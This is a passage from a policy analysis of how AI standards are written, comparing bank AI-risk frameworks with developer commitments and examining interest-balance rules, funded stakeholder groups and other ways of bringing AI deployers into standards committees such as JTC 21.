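| Responsibility for a failure | A bank's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Developers assign roles internally, and a board committee reads the auditors' reports |

For testing and monitoring, the finance framework is much more useful to a bank than the developers' promises. A bank that followed the framework would test the loan-screening system on applicants like its own and track how often loan officers overrode the scores. The developers' promises would not lead anyone to do either, because they are about whether a model is becoming dangerous.

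The banks' text is weaker on supplier documentation. It makes a bank responsible for examining its suppliers but gives it no right to information from them. KPMG says the framework is also intended for suppliers, but it is voluntary for them, as it is for banks. Developers, who hold the information, have at least promised to publish something about their models.

Each group has mostly written duties for its own members, which are probably the easiest kind to agree on. This leaves open what companies in different groups owe each other. Suppose a new version of the underlying model makes the loan-screening system reject 200 applicants who would have repaid. Under the finance framework, the bank should notice the change and let its officers override the scores, and its executives should be accountable for relying on the system. But neither the framework nor the developers' promises settle whether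 the software firm or the model developer owes the bank anything, which depends on contracts and national law.

The framework could still help a bank negotiate those contracts. The bank can tell the software firm that examiners are likely to ask for certain evidence and that it can't buy a system unless the firm provides that evidence. The glossary may help too, since one of its purposes is to make contract negotiations clearer. A large bank will benefit more than a small one, because the software firm would lose more business by refusing it.

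### Other reasons for the differences

The banks' participation explains only some of these differences. The general provisions on testing and monitoring come from NIST's framework, which is about three years older and covers every industry. The financial companies added the detail, including the adoption stages and the examples of evidence.

The groups also had different subjects. The Seoul commitments are about severe risks from the most capable models, while the oversight group was asked for tools that banks could use. If developers had received the oversight group's assignment, they would also have had to write about monitoring after launch, though they might have known less about loan officers' daily work.

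Regulation matters at least as much. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to validate their statistical models, including purchased ones, and to keep monitoring them. KPMG lists this guidance among the framework's references. Banks also remain responsible for work they hand to suppliers. Some of the framework therefore records what examiners already expected. The regulators have since proposed two new guidance documents on the risks of using suppliers, and in November 2026 they extended the comment periods by a month after the ABA and others asked for more time. Staffing companies, which lack such a supervisor, might write much less about monitoring.

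Canada has a similar forum, also hosted by public authorities with power over banks. On 29 October 2025, more than 50 experts from financial companies, other businesses, regulators and universities attended its workshop on AI and financial stability. The hosts were OSFI, which supervises the country's banks, the finance ministry, the central bank and the Global Risk Institute. A bank can't easily decline an invitation from its supervisor. The Canadian and American examples therefore show that deployers take part when their regulators organise the work, but not that they would take part in other forums.

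### What banks asked of international regulators

A consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, shows more directly what deployers want. The FSB had drafted sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, and the replies show what the industry would change in the draft.

Some of the industry's requests would improve safety. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components, data sources and dependencies behind each AI system. Suppose a bank uses systems from four vendors, and two of them are built on the same model. If someone finds a serious flaw in that model, the bank can use its lists to see which two systems are affected. The lists would formally be part of the bank's own records, but the bank could complete them only if its vendors disclosed what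 they had used, so deployers were in effect asking vendors for transparency that would help them manage risk.

The institute also described risks that a single developer or bank can easily miss. If many banks, insurers and asset managers rely on a few similar models, one failure could spread quickly through the financial system. AI agents at different institutions may also affect each other in ways that neither institution's own checks would detect. The institute asked regulators to treat dependence on a few models as a shared problem that needs coordinated oversight. Because generative AI can give different answers under identical conditions, the institute recommended continuous monitoring and spot checks by specialists instead of traditional one-off testing.

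But the institute also asked regulators to expect less explainability, meaning a bank's ability to show why a system produced a particular result. It argued that advanced models are too complex for banks to do this fully, and that regulators should rely mainly on governance, testing, monitoring and documentation. A bank could, for example, validate a system's inputs and outputs and introduce it in stages.

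There is a good technical case for this. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at an answer, and a rule requiring this would either ban such models or lead to convincing but false explanations. Testing a system on thousands of past loans may reveal more about its faults than any explanation would.

A farm worker who wants to contest a refusal needs to know why the bank turned down that particular application, and good average results on past loans don't explain that. A lighter duty helps the bank but may leave the applicant unable to spot a mistake. A bank could avoid this conflict by using a simpler model for loan decisions and keeping generative AI for other work, but the institute's reply doesn't propose such a limit.

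### Lighter duties

Other business groups have asked more openly for lighter rules. In their reply to the FSB, BPI, which lobbies for large American banks, and IIB, which lobbies for international banks, urged regulators to let banks adapt quickly and to avoid restrictive measures aimed only at banks. This is partly a fair point about competition. In the U.S. Treasury's December 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, respondents to a public consultation had already pointed out that supervision of AI differs between banks and other financial companies. A strict rule for banks alone could push loan applicants towards online lenders with weaker safeguards. Extending the rule to those lenders would also solve the problem, though at a higher cost to the industry as a whole.

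In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce raised broader objections in written testimony to the New York City Council on ten AI proposals (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber argued that the proposals' definitions could cover ordinary customer service and office software. It also objected to the combination of fines, private lawsuits, rewards for whistleblowers and possible criminal penalties, and asked the city to establish clear standards before enforcing the rules.

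Asking for standards first is reasonable, since a company can't estimate the cost of a rule that nobody has written yet. But it also gives companies a reason to let the standards run late. In the EU, late standards helped postpone deployers' duties for high-risk AI systems.

The Chamber represents businesses of all kinds, including technology companies, so its testimony is weaker evidence of what deployers want than the banks' replies to the FSB. Together, the two sources suggest that deployers added to a standards committee would push for more disclosure from suppliers and fewer duties for themselves. Whether the standard improved would depend on who else was there to resist the push for fewer duties.

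### Small companies, customers and staff

Small companies appear often in these arguments. The Chamber testified that most small businesses in New York worry about having to follow a patchwork of state laws on AI and privacy. The Treasury presented the oversight group's documents as especially useful to small and medium-sized financial institutions, and had noted in its 2024 report that smaller firms lack resources and depend on suppliers.

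However, large organisations did much of the visible work. ABA Banking Journal names two co-authors, the ABA itself and PNC. Community banks took part in the framework, and the ABA represents many of them. In its reply to the FSB, the ABA offered case studies from community banks, many of them very small. The Cyber Risk Institute also supported adjusting requirements to an institution's size, so that small banks don't face compliance costs suited to large ones.

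Large and small banks agree on that, but they probably agree less on what vendors should have to disclose. JPMorgan can refuse to buy a system until the vendor provides the information it wants. A community bank usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, so it would gain more from a binding duty to disclose than from a voluntary framework that leaves disclosure to negotiation. The large banks may have had less reason to raise the issue, and there is no evidence that they overruled the small ones.

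Customers had even less access. The Treasury says that executives, regulators and "other key stakeholders" took part in the oversight group. These stakeholders may have included consumer groups, but the Treasury doesn't name any. It says the framework will help to protect consumers, and regulators are supposed to look after their interests, but neither gives borrowers or their representatives a part in writing the framework.

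The FSB's open consultation did better in this respect. Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed in its *Response to Consultation* with the regulators' account of AI's benefits and risks. It also praised them for recognising that a bank can create risks by not adopting AI, for example by missing fraud. A committee that included both consumer advocates and banks would therefore have some common ground to start from.

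The absence of customers matters more when they have less legal protection. ABA Banking Journal reported in November 2026 that the American consumer finance regulator wants to remove "disparate impact" from its fair lending rules, and that consumer groups and vendors have sued to stop it. Disparate impact covers practices that harm one protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. A score that marks down seasonal income could do this if most of the affected farm workers belong to one ethnic group. The finance framework includes fairness among its principles, but it is voluntary, so a bank that follows it can decide for itself how much unequal treatment to accept.

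Patients and hospital staff can also be left out of AI forums. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes an executive roundtable at which leaders from government, healthcare and industry agreed on three priorities for AI: cooperation between the public and private sectors, a national framework, and trust as a condition of adoption. The single meeting produced no standard. Hospital executives can explain what it costs to connect a new system to old records, but a nurse is more likely to know how many false alarms it takes before staff ignore them, and a patient may want to know whether anyone checked the system's advice.

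## Standards bodies that limit each interest's share of the votes

Hospital executives, nurses and patients can want different things from the same AI system, so a committee's decision may depend on how many of each have a vote. Some American standards bodies sort committee members into interest categories, such as producer, user and general interest, and apply a balance rule, which limits the share of members or votes that one category may hold. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, has no such rule. If it adopted one, AI suppliers would probably lose some influence, but whether deployers gained any would depend on how the categories were drawn.

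### ANSI's two limits

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards. Their texts can become American National Standards only if the organisations follow ANSI's procedures. The current edition of these procedures (ANSI, 2025) limits each interest category's share of the group that votes on a standard. No category should make up more than a third of the members if the standard is related to safety, or a majority if it is not. Either limit could arguably apply to a standard on credit scoring, since a wrongly refused loan injures nobody physically.

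The difference matters under a voting rule like ANSI's example, which requires approval from two-thirds of those voting for or against. Suppose a group has 30 members, ten of them producers. If everyone votes and only the producers object, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds. But if one of the other members abstains, only 19 of 29 approve, which is just under two-thirds, and the producers block it. Under the looser limit, the group could have 15 producers, who could block any text without help. Neither limit would let producers pass a standard alone.

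ANSI's numerical limits are less strict than they appear. A group that exceeds them has to reach out to the missing interests, but it doesn't have to stop work if nobody responds. Under wording that ANSI (2021) proposed, ANSI's review board and auditors may ask for evidence of the outreach. An organisation can also ask ANSI to approve a different formula. A separate rule bans any one interest from dominating the process through numbers, leadership or influence. However, ANSI requires a test for dominance only if someone with a direct interest complains in writing, and a bank that doesn't follow a committee is unlikely to realise it has reason to complain.

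The organisation running the committee defines the categories. It must consider having at least producers, users and general interest. It may add others, such as labour or insurance, but not to avoid the balance requirements. It must also actively seek users' views.

ANSI's disclosure rule is perhaps its most useful one for the dispute over JTC 21. Anyone with an interest in a standard can ask for each voting member's name, affiliation and category. If a member serves as an individual, the organisation must name any sponsor who pays for that member's participation. Outsiders need this information to check whether a committee is balanced, but CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct keeps much of it confidential.

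### ASTM's limit on producers

ASTM International, which writes standards for materials, products and services, limits only the producers' share of the votes. Under its regulations (ASTM, 2023), a committee is balanced when its users, consumers and general interest members together have at least as many votes as its producers. This rule applies to every committee that writes standards for things offered for sale.

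A producer is a member whose organisation makes or sells products the committee covers. A user's organisation buys or uses those products for work, while a consumer buys them for personal use or represents people who do. Everyone else, such as academics, belongs to the general interest category. A member who could count as a producer can't count as a user, so a bank that buys its loan-screening system would be a user, but one that builds its own would probably be a producer. This rule is a sensible guard against developers who present themselves as customers, but it could also make the largest banks producers, even though they are the deployers with the most staff to spare for committee work.

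The chair of each subcommittee classifies its members, who can appeal the decision. ASTM then applies stricter rules than ANSI. A committee can't put a standard to a ballot until the committee is in balance, and it withholds the official vote from a new member who would upset that balance. ASTM's *Roster Maintenance* (2025), a training document for committee officers, explains that the vote is withheld when producers' votes would outweigh the rest. A producer without an official vote can still attend, comment and object, and the committee has to consider the objection.

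ASTM also gives each organisation one official vote, however many people it sends. According to ASTM's *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements*, this puts small firms on an equal footing with multinationals. The regulations make an exception for parts of an organisation that operate almost independently and have clearly separate interests, such as a corporation's research and marketing departments. A large developer might therefore be able to argue for a second vote.

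The right to object could help a small group of banks more than the limit on producers does. Suppose an ASTM subcommittee has 40 official votes, half of them held by producers, and one bank votes against a draft because it includes no duty to warn customers of changes. The bank must give its reasons in writing. The subcommittee can proceed only if two-thirds of those voting on the objection find the reasons unpersuasive. If all 40 members vote, the producers need 27 votes, so they need seven allies. The draft then goes to the main committee, where 90% of those voting for or against must approve it. If the main committee also had 40 votes, five against would stop the draft.

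Producers can use the same rules to block a duty they dislike. Fourteen of them could stop the subcommittee from dismissing an objection to it, and the draft would then come off the ballot. ASTM's procedure therefore does more to help users block a bad new clause than to help them get a good one added.

### The NFPA's interest categories

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes fire and building codes, many of which American states and cities have adopted as law. Each committee member belongs to one of nine interest categories, and no category may make up more than a third of a committee, as Campus Safety's *How NFPA Committees Develop Codes* explains. A 13-member Standards Council appoints the members and hears final appeals, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *The NFPA Standards Council*.

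The NFPA also shows the public who sits in each category. In June 2024 its committee on building construction had 23 voting members, on the roster in NFPA (2024):

| Category | Voting members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 5 | Associations for wood, concrete and gypsum |
| Special experts | 5 | Engineering and consulting firms |
| Users | 4 | Marriott Vacations Worldwide, the agency that runs federal buildings |
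| Enforcing authorities | 4 | A fire marshal's office, Qatar's civil defence |
| Labour | 2 | The firefighters' union |
| Insurance | 2 | FM Global |
| Testing laboratories | 1 | UL |

A committee of 23 can have at most seven members from any one category, and no category was close to that limit. Manufacturers could have added four members before reaching a third of the enlarged committee.

Marriott Vacations Worldwide depends on building products that other companies make and on rules about their safety, much as a company that deploys AI depends on other companies' AI products and the rules for them. Its seat shows that such a company will sometimes do committee work, but not that it joined because of the balance rule. A hotel company can be liable for a fire, which gives it a strong reason to attend.

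The fourth user on the roster is a consultant who represents the Semiconductor Industry Association. Chip makers use buildings, so the label is fair, but on an AI committee the same association would belong with the producers. Each committee therefore has to classify members by their interest in its particular standard, and can't simply reuse another committee's list of "user organisations".

Special experts are harder to classify, because an engineering firm may work for manufacturers one month and building owners the next. If another interest has hired a member to represent it on an issue, the NFPA asks the member to declare this and not vote on that issue. Minutes from another committee record that no member made such a declaration (NFPA, 2024). There may well have been nothing to declare, but the rule depends on members to report themselves.

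The Standards Council prefers to appoint associations rather than single companies as members because it believes associations represent more of the people affected. A hospital association would probably have a better chance of a seat than a single hospital group.

### Stages without a limit

ASTM's balance rule doesn't apply to task groups, the informal groups that subcommittees set up for particular jobs, such as drafting. ASTM encourages task groups to include a range of interests but doesn't require it. People who aren't ASTM members can join, so a bank could take part cheaply. But if only software firms turned up, they could choose the structure and most of the wording before the balanced subcommittee voted. Early drafts have given companies a similar advantage in JTC 21.

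The NFPA's limit on committee seats doesn't apply at the technical meeting, where members of the association can vote on amendments after the committees finish. In June 2026, one amendment to the code for petrol stations and repair garages passed by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026), so it would have failed if 28 people had changed sides.

An organised industry can do well in a vote of that size. The National Fire Sprinkler Association's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) urged eligible readers to take part. The association, whose representative counts as a manufacturer on the building committee, has more than 90 members and staff on NFPA committees. Nothing suggests that it decided the vote on petrol stations. The NFPA also requires voters to have joined six months before the meeting, so a company can't enrol its staff the week before, though it can still enrol them in time if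 it plans ahead.

### Who counts as a user

A balance rule helps deployers mainly when they have a category of their own. The categories ANSI lists for three American projects from 2026 vary. A project on repairing medical devices has a category for users, alongside industry, regulators and general interest. A project on cash machines lists banks first among those it will affect, but its only categories are consumers, producers and general interest. Banks could count as consumers because they buy the machines, or as producers because they sell a cash service to the public. A third project, on nuclear reactors in space, puts consultants in a different category from designers and manufacturers.

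The word "user" can also mean someone who uses the standard. IAPMO, a plumbing-code body that also has a one-third limit, uses the word this way. Its *Classification of Committee Members* defines users as organisations that are subject to a document or choose to follow it, and consumers as final buyers of an affected product who aren't already users.

IAPMO's definition of a user would give odd results if applied to EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. The standard places requirements on the software firm that sells the loan-screening system, so the firm would count as both a user and a manufacturer. The bank that buys the system has no direct duties under the standard, so it would count as a consumer, like its own loan applicants. The European Commission used "user" in IAPMO's sense when it defended industry's role in JTC 21. If a rule reserved a third of the committee's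 places for users in that sense, AI providers could fill them.

### A one-third limit on the JTC 21 sample

Corporate Europe Observatory's non-random LinkedIn sample of JTC 21 contains 143 people, 54 of them from companies. Although the people in the sample draft standards and don't vote on them, the figures can still illustrate how limits on each interest's share of the votes would work.

If the 89 others stay, companies can have at most 44 of 133 members (33.1%) without exceeding one third. A 45th company member would raise the share to 33.6%, so ten of the 54 would have to leave or lose their votes.

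Counting the 24 consultants in the sample with the companies would change the result a great deal, putting 78 people in the business category and 65 outside it. The table compares a one-third limit with ASTM's rule that producers may have no more than half the votes, treating all companies as producers.

| Limit | Consultants count as | Business members before | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Others | 54 | 44 |
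| One-third | Business | 78 | 32 |
| Half | Others | 54 | 54 |
| Half | Business | 78 | 65 |

Companies could get around the stricter limit through consultants. Suppose the committee cuts its company members to 44 but still counts its 24 consultants among the other members. If companies had hired all the consultants, they would control 68 of 133 places, or 51%. The number they have actually hired is unknown, because consultants don't have to name their clients. ASTM puts a consultant in the same category as the client and treats the two as one voting interest, but this works only if the consultant admits to having a client. A consultant with several kinds of client is harder to classify, and ASTM allows consultants in its general interest category.

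ASTM's rule of one vote per organisation would restrict companies as much as the one-third limit. Six companies, including Microsoft and Philips, together had 18 employees in the sample. Giving each of the six one vote would remove 12 votes and leave companies with at most 42, which is under a third if the other 89 people keep their votes. Every company would still have a vote. But some of the 89 also shared an employer, so companies' true share would be a little higher.

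These limits would not bring in any banks. A one-third limit on "companies" treats a bank and a model developer alike, and the ten people who lost their places might be those who attended least. If, hypothetically, four of the 54 came from banks and hospital groups, all four could be among the ten.

If users had their own category, the other 50 company members would be the producers, and 93 people would be outside that category. The limit on producers would be 46, so four producers would leave and the four deployers would stay. But the limit wouldn't guarantee places for deployers, because if they then resigned, the committee would need to lose only two more producers to comply.

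The limit would give producers a reason to recruit deployers, though. If ten more experts from banks and hospitals joined, the committee could have up to 51 producers, so all 50 could stay. A developer might therefore encourage its customers to apply, presumably starting with the friendliest.

A separate category for users can also disadvantage people outside business. If producers and users can each hold a third of the votes, together they can hold two-thirds, which is enough to approve a standard under ANSI's example. A bank and its software supplier might disagree about documentation but agree that loan applicants should have fewer rights to an explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory would therefore have good reason to prefer one limit for all companies, even though that would help deployers less.

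### ISO 26000

ISO used interest categories differently for ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility. The experts who drafted it came from six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group that included researchers and consultants. Each country's standards body could nominate up to six experts, one from each group. The experts worked towards consensus on the text, and the countries then voted on it.

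This design prevented a national body from sending six people from industry. It would do less to include companies that use AI, because a bank and a software firm would both count as industry and compete for the same place. A country that wanted technical knowledge would probably choose the software firm.

Work on ISO 26000 began in 2005 and ended with publication in November 2010. EN 18286, which was late, took about three and a half years. One reason ISO 26000 took so long was its large group with six kinds of interest. Another was its scope, which includes human rights, working conditions, the environment and consumer protection. Almost any membership would have argued about those subjects.

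ISO 26000 also has little force. It gives recommendations rather than requirements and isn't meant for certification, so a company can't use it to prove anything to a regulator. ISO had decided to write guidance before the drafting started, so the six groups weren't responsible for this, but the decision probably made it easier for them to agree. Developers and banks would argue harder over a standard that determined which of them had to pay for testing.

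Equal nominations don't guarantee equal influence, because a large company can give its expert more help than a small charity can. To find out whose comments changed the text, someone would have to compare them with successive drafts.

### Evidence that balance matters

There is little evidence that balance rules change the content of standards, and even less that they make products safer. ASTM expects its mix of members to produce technically better standards, but this is not a finding. The voting arithmetic shows that a limit can take away one group's power to block a text, but not that the group would have used that power or that the resulting standard would prevent more fires or wrongful refusals.

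A fair test would be difficult. ANSI applies its requirements to every organisation it accredits, so few similar American committees without a balance rule are available for comparison. Fire deaths also depend on building materials, smoking, smoke alarms and fire services, so the effect of a committee's membership would be very hard to isolate.

In Jakobs's survey of e-mail committees, commercial and government users made up 39% of the people he approached in the ANSI group, against 7% at the ITU. This is weak evidence that ANSI's rules on seeking out users increased their participation, because it was also cheaper for American companies to attend meetings in their own country. Even if the rules did attract users, the survey doesn't show that those users changed the text of any standard.

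A better study could use the proposals, committee revisions and categories of committee members that the NFPA publishes to check whether users' proposals succeed as often as manufacturers' do. JTC 21 would have to disclose much more before anyone could do the same for the AI standards.

### Committees in which countries vote

A limit on each interest's share of the votes can't apply directly to the final vote on a European standard, because the voters are national standards bodies. Under EU law, only those bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Giving votes to banks, developers and trade unions would require changing the law, and small countries might fear that interests based in large ones would outvote them.

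National mirror committees are a more practical place for a limit, since they decide how their countries vote. ANSI, the American member of ISO, is already familiar with interest categories. A limit could drastically cut industry's votes, however. Industry has 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee. If the other 22 stayed, a one-third limit would leave industry 11 votes, and ASTM's limit of one half would leave it 22. If deployers had their own category, some of the 30 would move into it, and fewer would lose their votes.

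One country could adopt such a rule alone, but it would have little effect on a vote among 34 countries. A multinational that lost influence in the Netherlands would still have committee members in France and the United Kingdom. Most countries would need to adopt the rule and use similar definitions. Otherwise, the same company could count as a producer in one committee and a user in another.

JTC 21's working groups could also use ISO 26000's method and ask each country to nominate experts from several categories, including deployers. Deployers could then influence the drafts, while countries would still cast the votes. Large countries could probably find a willing expert from a bank or hospital. A small country that sends one expert, or none, couldn't fill several categories, and a strict requirement might discourage it from sending anyone. Limiting each category's share of a whole working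 group would avoid that problem, but someone would have to decide which country's expert gives up a place.

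## Standards bodies that pay for or reserve places

A limit on votes can restrain groups that already attend, but it doesn't pay for anyone's travel or working hours. Some organisations address absence more directly by funding groups that couldn't otherwise take part, or by reserving seats for people who will have to apply the rules. The EU funds four such groups, but none represents large companies that use AI. The closest models for deployers come from other fields, mainly accounting and payment cards.

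### The EU's four funded organisations

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* allows the European Union to finance European organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman how much these grants averaged per year. CEN reports how many of its committees, working groups and other bodies each organisation had access to in 2025.

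| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | CEN bodies open to it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | 212 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | 236 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover every kind of standard, from cement to toys. If each organisation divided its grant evenly among the CEN bodies, SBS would have less than €8,000 for each and ECOS about €3,500. The true amounts are probably lower, because the grants also pay for policy work and publicity. If an active committee seat cost €100,000 a year, as in the invented example of the developer and the 1,000 deployers, ETUC's whole grant would pay for fewer than four. Each organisation therefore has to concentrate on a few committees and only monitor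 the rest, as ECOS does with AI.

The funding conditions favour organisations with broad support. The organisation that represents small firms must be non-governmental and non-profit, and have a mandate from small-business organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27.

ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS can all send experts to the working groups that write drafts, but they can only observe the technical committees, without a vote. They can also file a formal Opinion on a draft during the public enquiry and again at the voting stage. SBS gained this right in September 2024, and the other three in 2017. A committee has to consider an Opinion and reply, especially if it is unfavourable, but can then go ahead anyway. CEN received 57 Opinions in 2025, 15 of them unfavourable. Those numbers don't show whether any committee changed its draft in response.

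### What the funding achieved on AI

Two of the four organisations hold influential positions in JTC 21. SBS convenes the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, which the committee created in January 2023 on the joint initiative of SBS and ETUC. The task group meets monthly and helps produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It has also proposed measures to widen participation, but a bank or hospital outside the committee can't read them because they are on the committee's internal platform.

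The grants very likely explain some of this activity, since most small organisations can't spare the time to follow the drafts. It is harder to show that the funded organisations changed the standards, for example in the passages on consulting workers in the draft of EN 18286. A convenor has to find agreement among all the experts in the group, so SBS couldn't simply write in what small firms wanted.

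For deployers, SBS is the most useful of the four. An organisation on the committee is supposed to represent a staffing agency with ten employees that buys software to screen job applicants. A staffing company with 10,000 employees has no such representative, although it may use the same software.

### The Commission's 2025 evaluation

In June 2025 the Commission published an evaluation of the regulation. It found that EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs, and that their total funding rose between 2015 and 2023 as their workload grew. They also took part in more technical discussions. But they still had trouble contributing to international standards, and uneven participation at national level weakened their influence in Europe. According to the evaluation, the main causes were long procedures, the cost of taking part, standards bodies' internal governance, and a lack of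 awareness and skills.

Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a summary of the evaluation, reports that the regulation's benefits seem to outweigh its costs overall, although sending experts remains expensive. The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) reports that the regulation was "moderately effective" in speeding up the development of harmonised standards.

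ANEC (2025) gave a less favourable account, reporting that its own EU funding was about €400,000 lower in real terms in 2025 than in 2007, while the scope of its work had grown. Both accounts can be true, because the Commission compared the combined budgets of four organisations over a shorter period. ANEC's experience suggests that a grant can gradually lose its value if nobody adjusts it for inflation and extra work.

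### Large deployers and the 2026 proposal

A large bank or private hospital group fits none of the four funded categories. European standards bodies have a general duty to encourage companies to take part, but they usually meet it by leaving companies to join through their national bodies. Companies can sometimes take part through a research project instead. CEN and CENELEC let a project send a representative to technical meetings as an expert, and two projects began such links with JTC 21 in 2025, including AIRISE, the group that promotes AI in manufacturing.

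Associations with a formal link to CEN or CENELEC can also join the temporary groups that comment on the Commission's draft requests for standards. A European association of hospitals or insurers could ask there for a standard on deployers' own duties. It would have a better chance of getting one than if it waited for the public enquiry, when the request has already fixed the standard's subject.

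On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen standards bodies' obligations to involve small and medium-sized firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. Public hospitals and tax offices could benefit as public authorities, but the list doesn't include large private deployers. An international bank can afford to send an expert, so there is good reason not to subsidise such companies. Standards bodies could reserve a seat for deployers without subsidising them, but the Commission doesn't appear to have proposed this.

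In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two other small-firm associations warn that the proposal seems to confine their role to standards that the Commission requests. That would make little difference to the ten subjects in the AI request, but it could weaken small firms' voice on international AI standards and on JTC 21's projects outside the request, some of which could help deployers. The associations also fear that free access to standards will use up money that now pays for experts. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they called in December for stronger representation of small firms.

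### The Private Company Council

American accounting has a permanent council for companies that have to apply rules written largely for others. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the country's accounting standards, and companies without publicly traded shares often follow them because their banks ask for accounts in that form. Many of these companies complained that the standards served stock market investors and cost too much to apply. In 2011 an expert panel recommended a separate board for private companies. FASB's parent foundation rejected that idea and created the Private Company Council in 2012 instead.

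The council includes people who prepare, audit and use private companies' accounts. By a two-thirds vote, it can propose an exception for private companies to an existing standard, but the exception takes effect only if a majority of FASB's members endorse it. If they don't, FASB has to explain why in writing. The council only advises on new standards.

The council's first success was a simpler rule for goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. A company that pays $12 million for a firm whose net assets are worth $10 million records $2 million of goodwill. Under the ordinary rules, it had to check at least once a year whether the goodwill had lost value, which could mean hiring a valuation specialist. Since January 2014, a private company has been able to write the goodwill off evenly over ten years, at $200,000 a year in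 this example, and test it only when there are signs that it has lost value.

A similar council for AI could propose a simpler way for small hospitals to carry out a monitoring duty, and the standards committee would have to respond. The council would probably ask for lighter duties more often than stricter ones, as the accounting council did with goodwill. The accounting council partly guards against this by including people who rely on the accounts, such as lenders. A council of deployers would need representatives of patients or borrowers for the same reason.

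### Merchants and banks in payment card security

The payment card industry looks more like the market for AI models, because a few powerful companies write rules for many customers. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. Its main standard sets out how shops, banks and payment processors must protect card data, and the card companies enforce it through contracts. Companies that have to follow the standard can pay to become participating organisations, which lets them comment on drafts and vote for members of a board of advisors, but the card companies keep control of the council.

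In April 2015 the council told companies to stop relying on certain old encryption methods by the end of June 2016. Eight months later it postponed the deadline to June 2018, after merchants, processors and banks had described the practical problems. A shop that switched too early could lose customers whose old browsers or devices didn't support the newer methods. The board of advisors was not solely responsible for the delay, since the council also heard from many other companies. The delay also left some card data under weak encryption for longer.

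This arrangement would suit the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A board of hospitals, banks and power companies could comment on the standards for incident reports, while the founders kept the final decision. The founders might well accept that because they would give up little power. For the same reason, deployers would probably not be able to use the board to secure a duty that developers strongly oppose.

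### Travel money for fire officials

The NFPA pays most of the travel costs of public officials who enforce fire codes and sit on its committees. A town's fire marshal has to apply the codes every day but may have almost no travel budget. These officials have full votes, unlike the EU's four organisations.

It would be hard to trace a particular clause to the travel money, since some officials would have attended without it. The method is still a good model for regional hospitals and small public authorities that use AI, though less so for a large bank. But travel money doesn't replace the hours a hospital loses while its expert reads drafts.

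### Remote meetings, free texts and summaries

Cheaper measures can help people who already want to take part. Remote meetings save travel costs, but participants in the EU code of practice found that these meetings didn't guarantee that they would be heard. National standards bodies can also accept comments online, and CEN reports that 31 of its 34 members had a platform for comments on draft national standards in 2025.

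Not everyone can use these tools equally well. At a hearing summarised in the EESC's *Expert hearing*, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that civil society organisations face financial barriers and people with disabilities face accessibility barriers, particularly at national level. He wanted an accountable body to replace the present standards organisations in developing harmonised standards.

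The Commission's proposal would give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law. Small firms could then read a standard without paying for it, but usually only after the vote on it. Free drafts would be more useful, although the Internet Engineering Task Force's free drafts brought it few commercial users.

A plain summary of each draft might help more. For the standard on human oversight, a two-page summary could describe the screens a bank's loan officers would see, the training the software firm could recommend and the clauses still in dispute. The bank could then decide whether the full draft was worth reading. ETUC's newsletter provides some of this information for AI standards, but it covers dozens of projects and doesn't estimate what each clause would cost a deployer. The committee would have to relax its rules on confidential drafts to publish such summaries before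 the public enquiry.

### Trials of a draft

A standards body can also ask a draft's future users to try it before the vote. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the first version of a voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI and invited organisations to test it during the second half of the year. More than 350 stakeholders took part, and the group released a revised checklist in July 2020.

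JTC 21 could do something similar with its draft on human oversight. For example, twenty banks, hospitals and staffing companies could each spend ten staff days applying the draft to a system they already use. In a bank, loan officers could process old applications with the controls the draft requires. They would record how long each file took, which warnings they understood and whether they caught errors planted in the scores. The committee would learn from the people who do the work, and the bank wouldn't need an expert in committee procedure.

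If a staff day costs €600, the trial would cost each participant €6,000 and all twenty together €120,000. The total is only slightly more than the cost of one seat for a year in the invented example. Small participants might still need someone to cover their costs.

A trial has weaknesses too. The volunteers would probably be better organised than the average deployer, so the draft could work for them and fail elsewhere. They would also notice their own costs more readily than harm to applicants, so consumer and worker representatives should help design the trial and see its results. The trial is best run before the public enquiry, while the working group can still change the draft's structure.

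### Whether more seats slow the work

More members usually mean more comments, and JTC 21 is already late. EUbusiness reports that a European standard takes six years on average to develop, and the Commission hopes to cut that to four.

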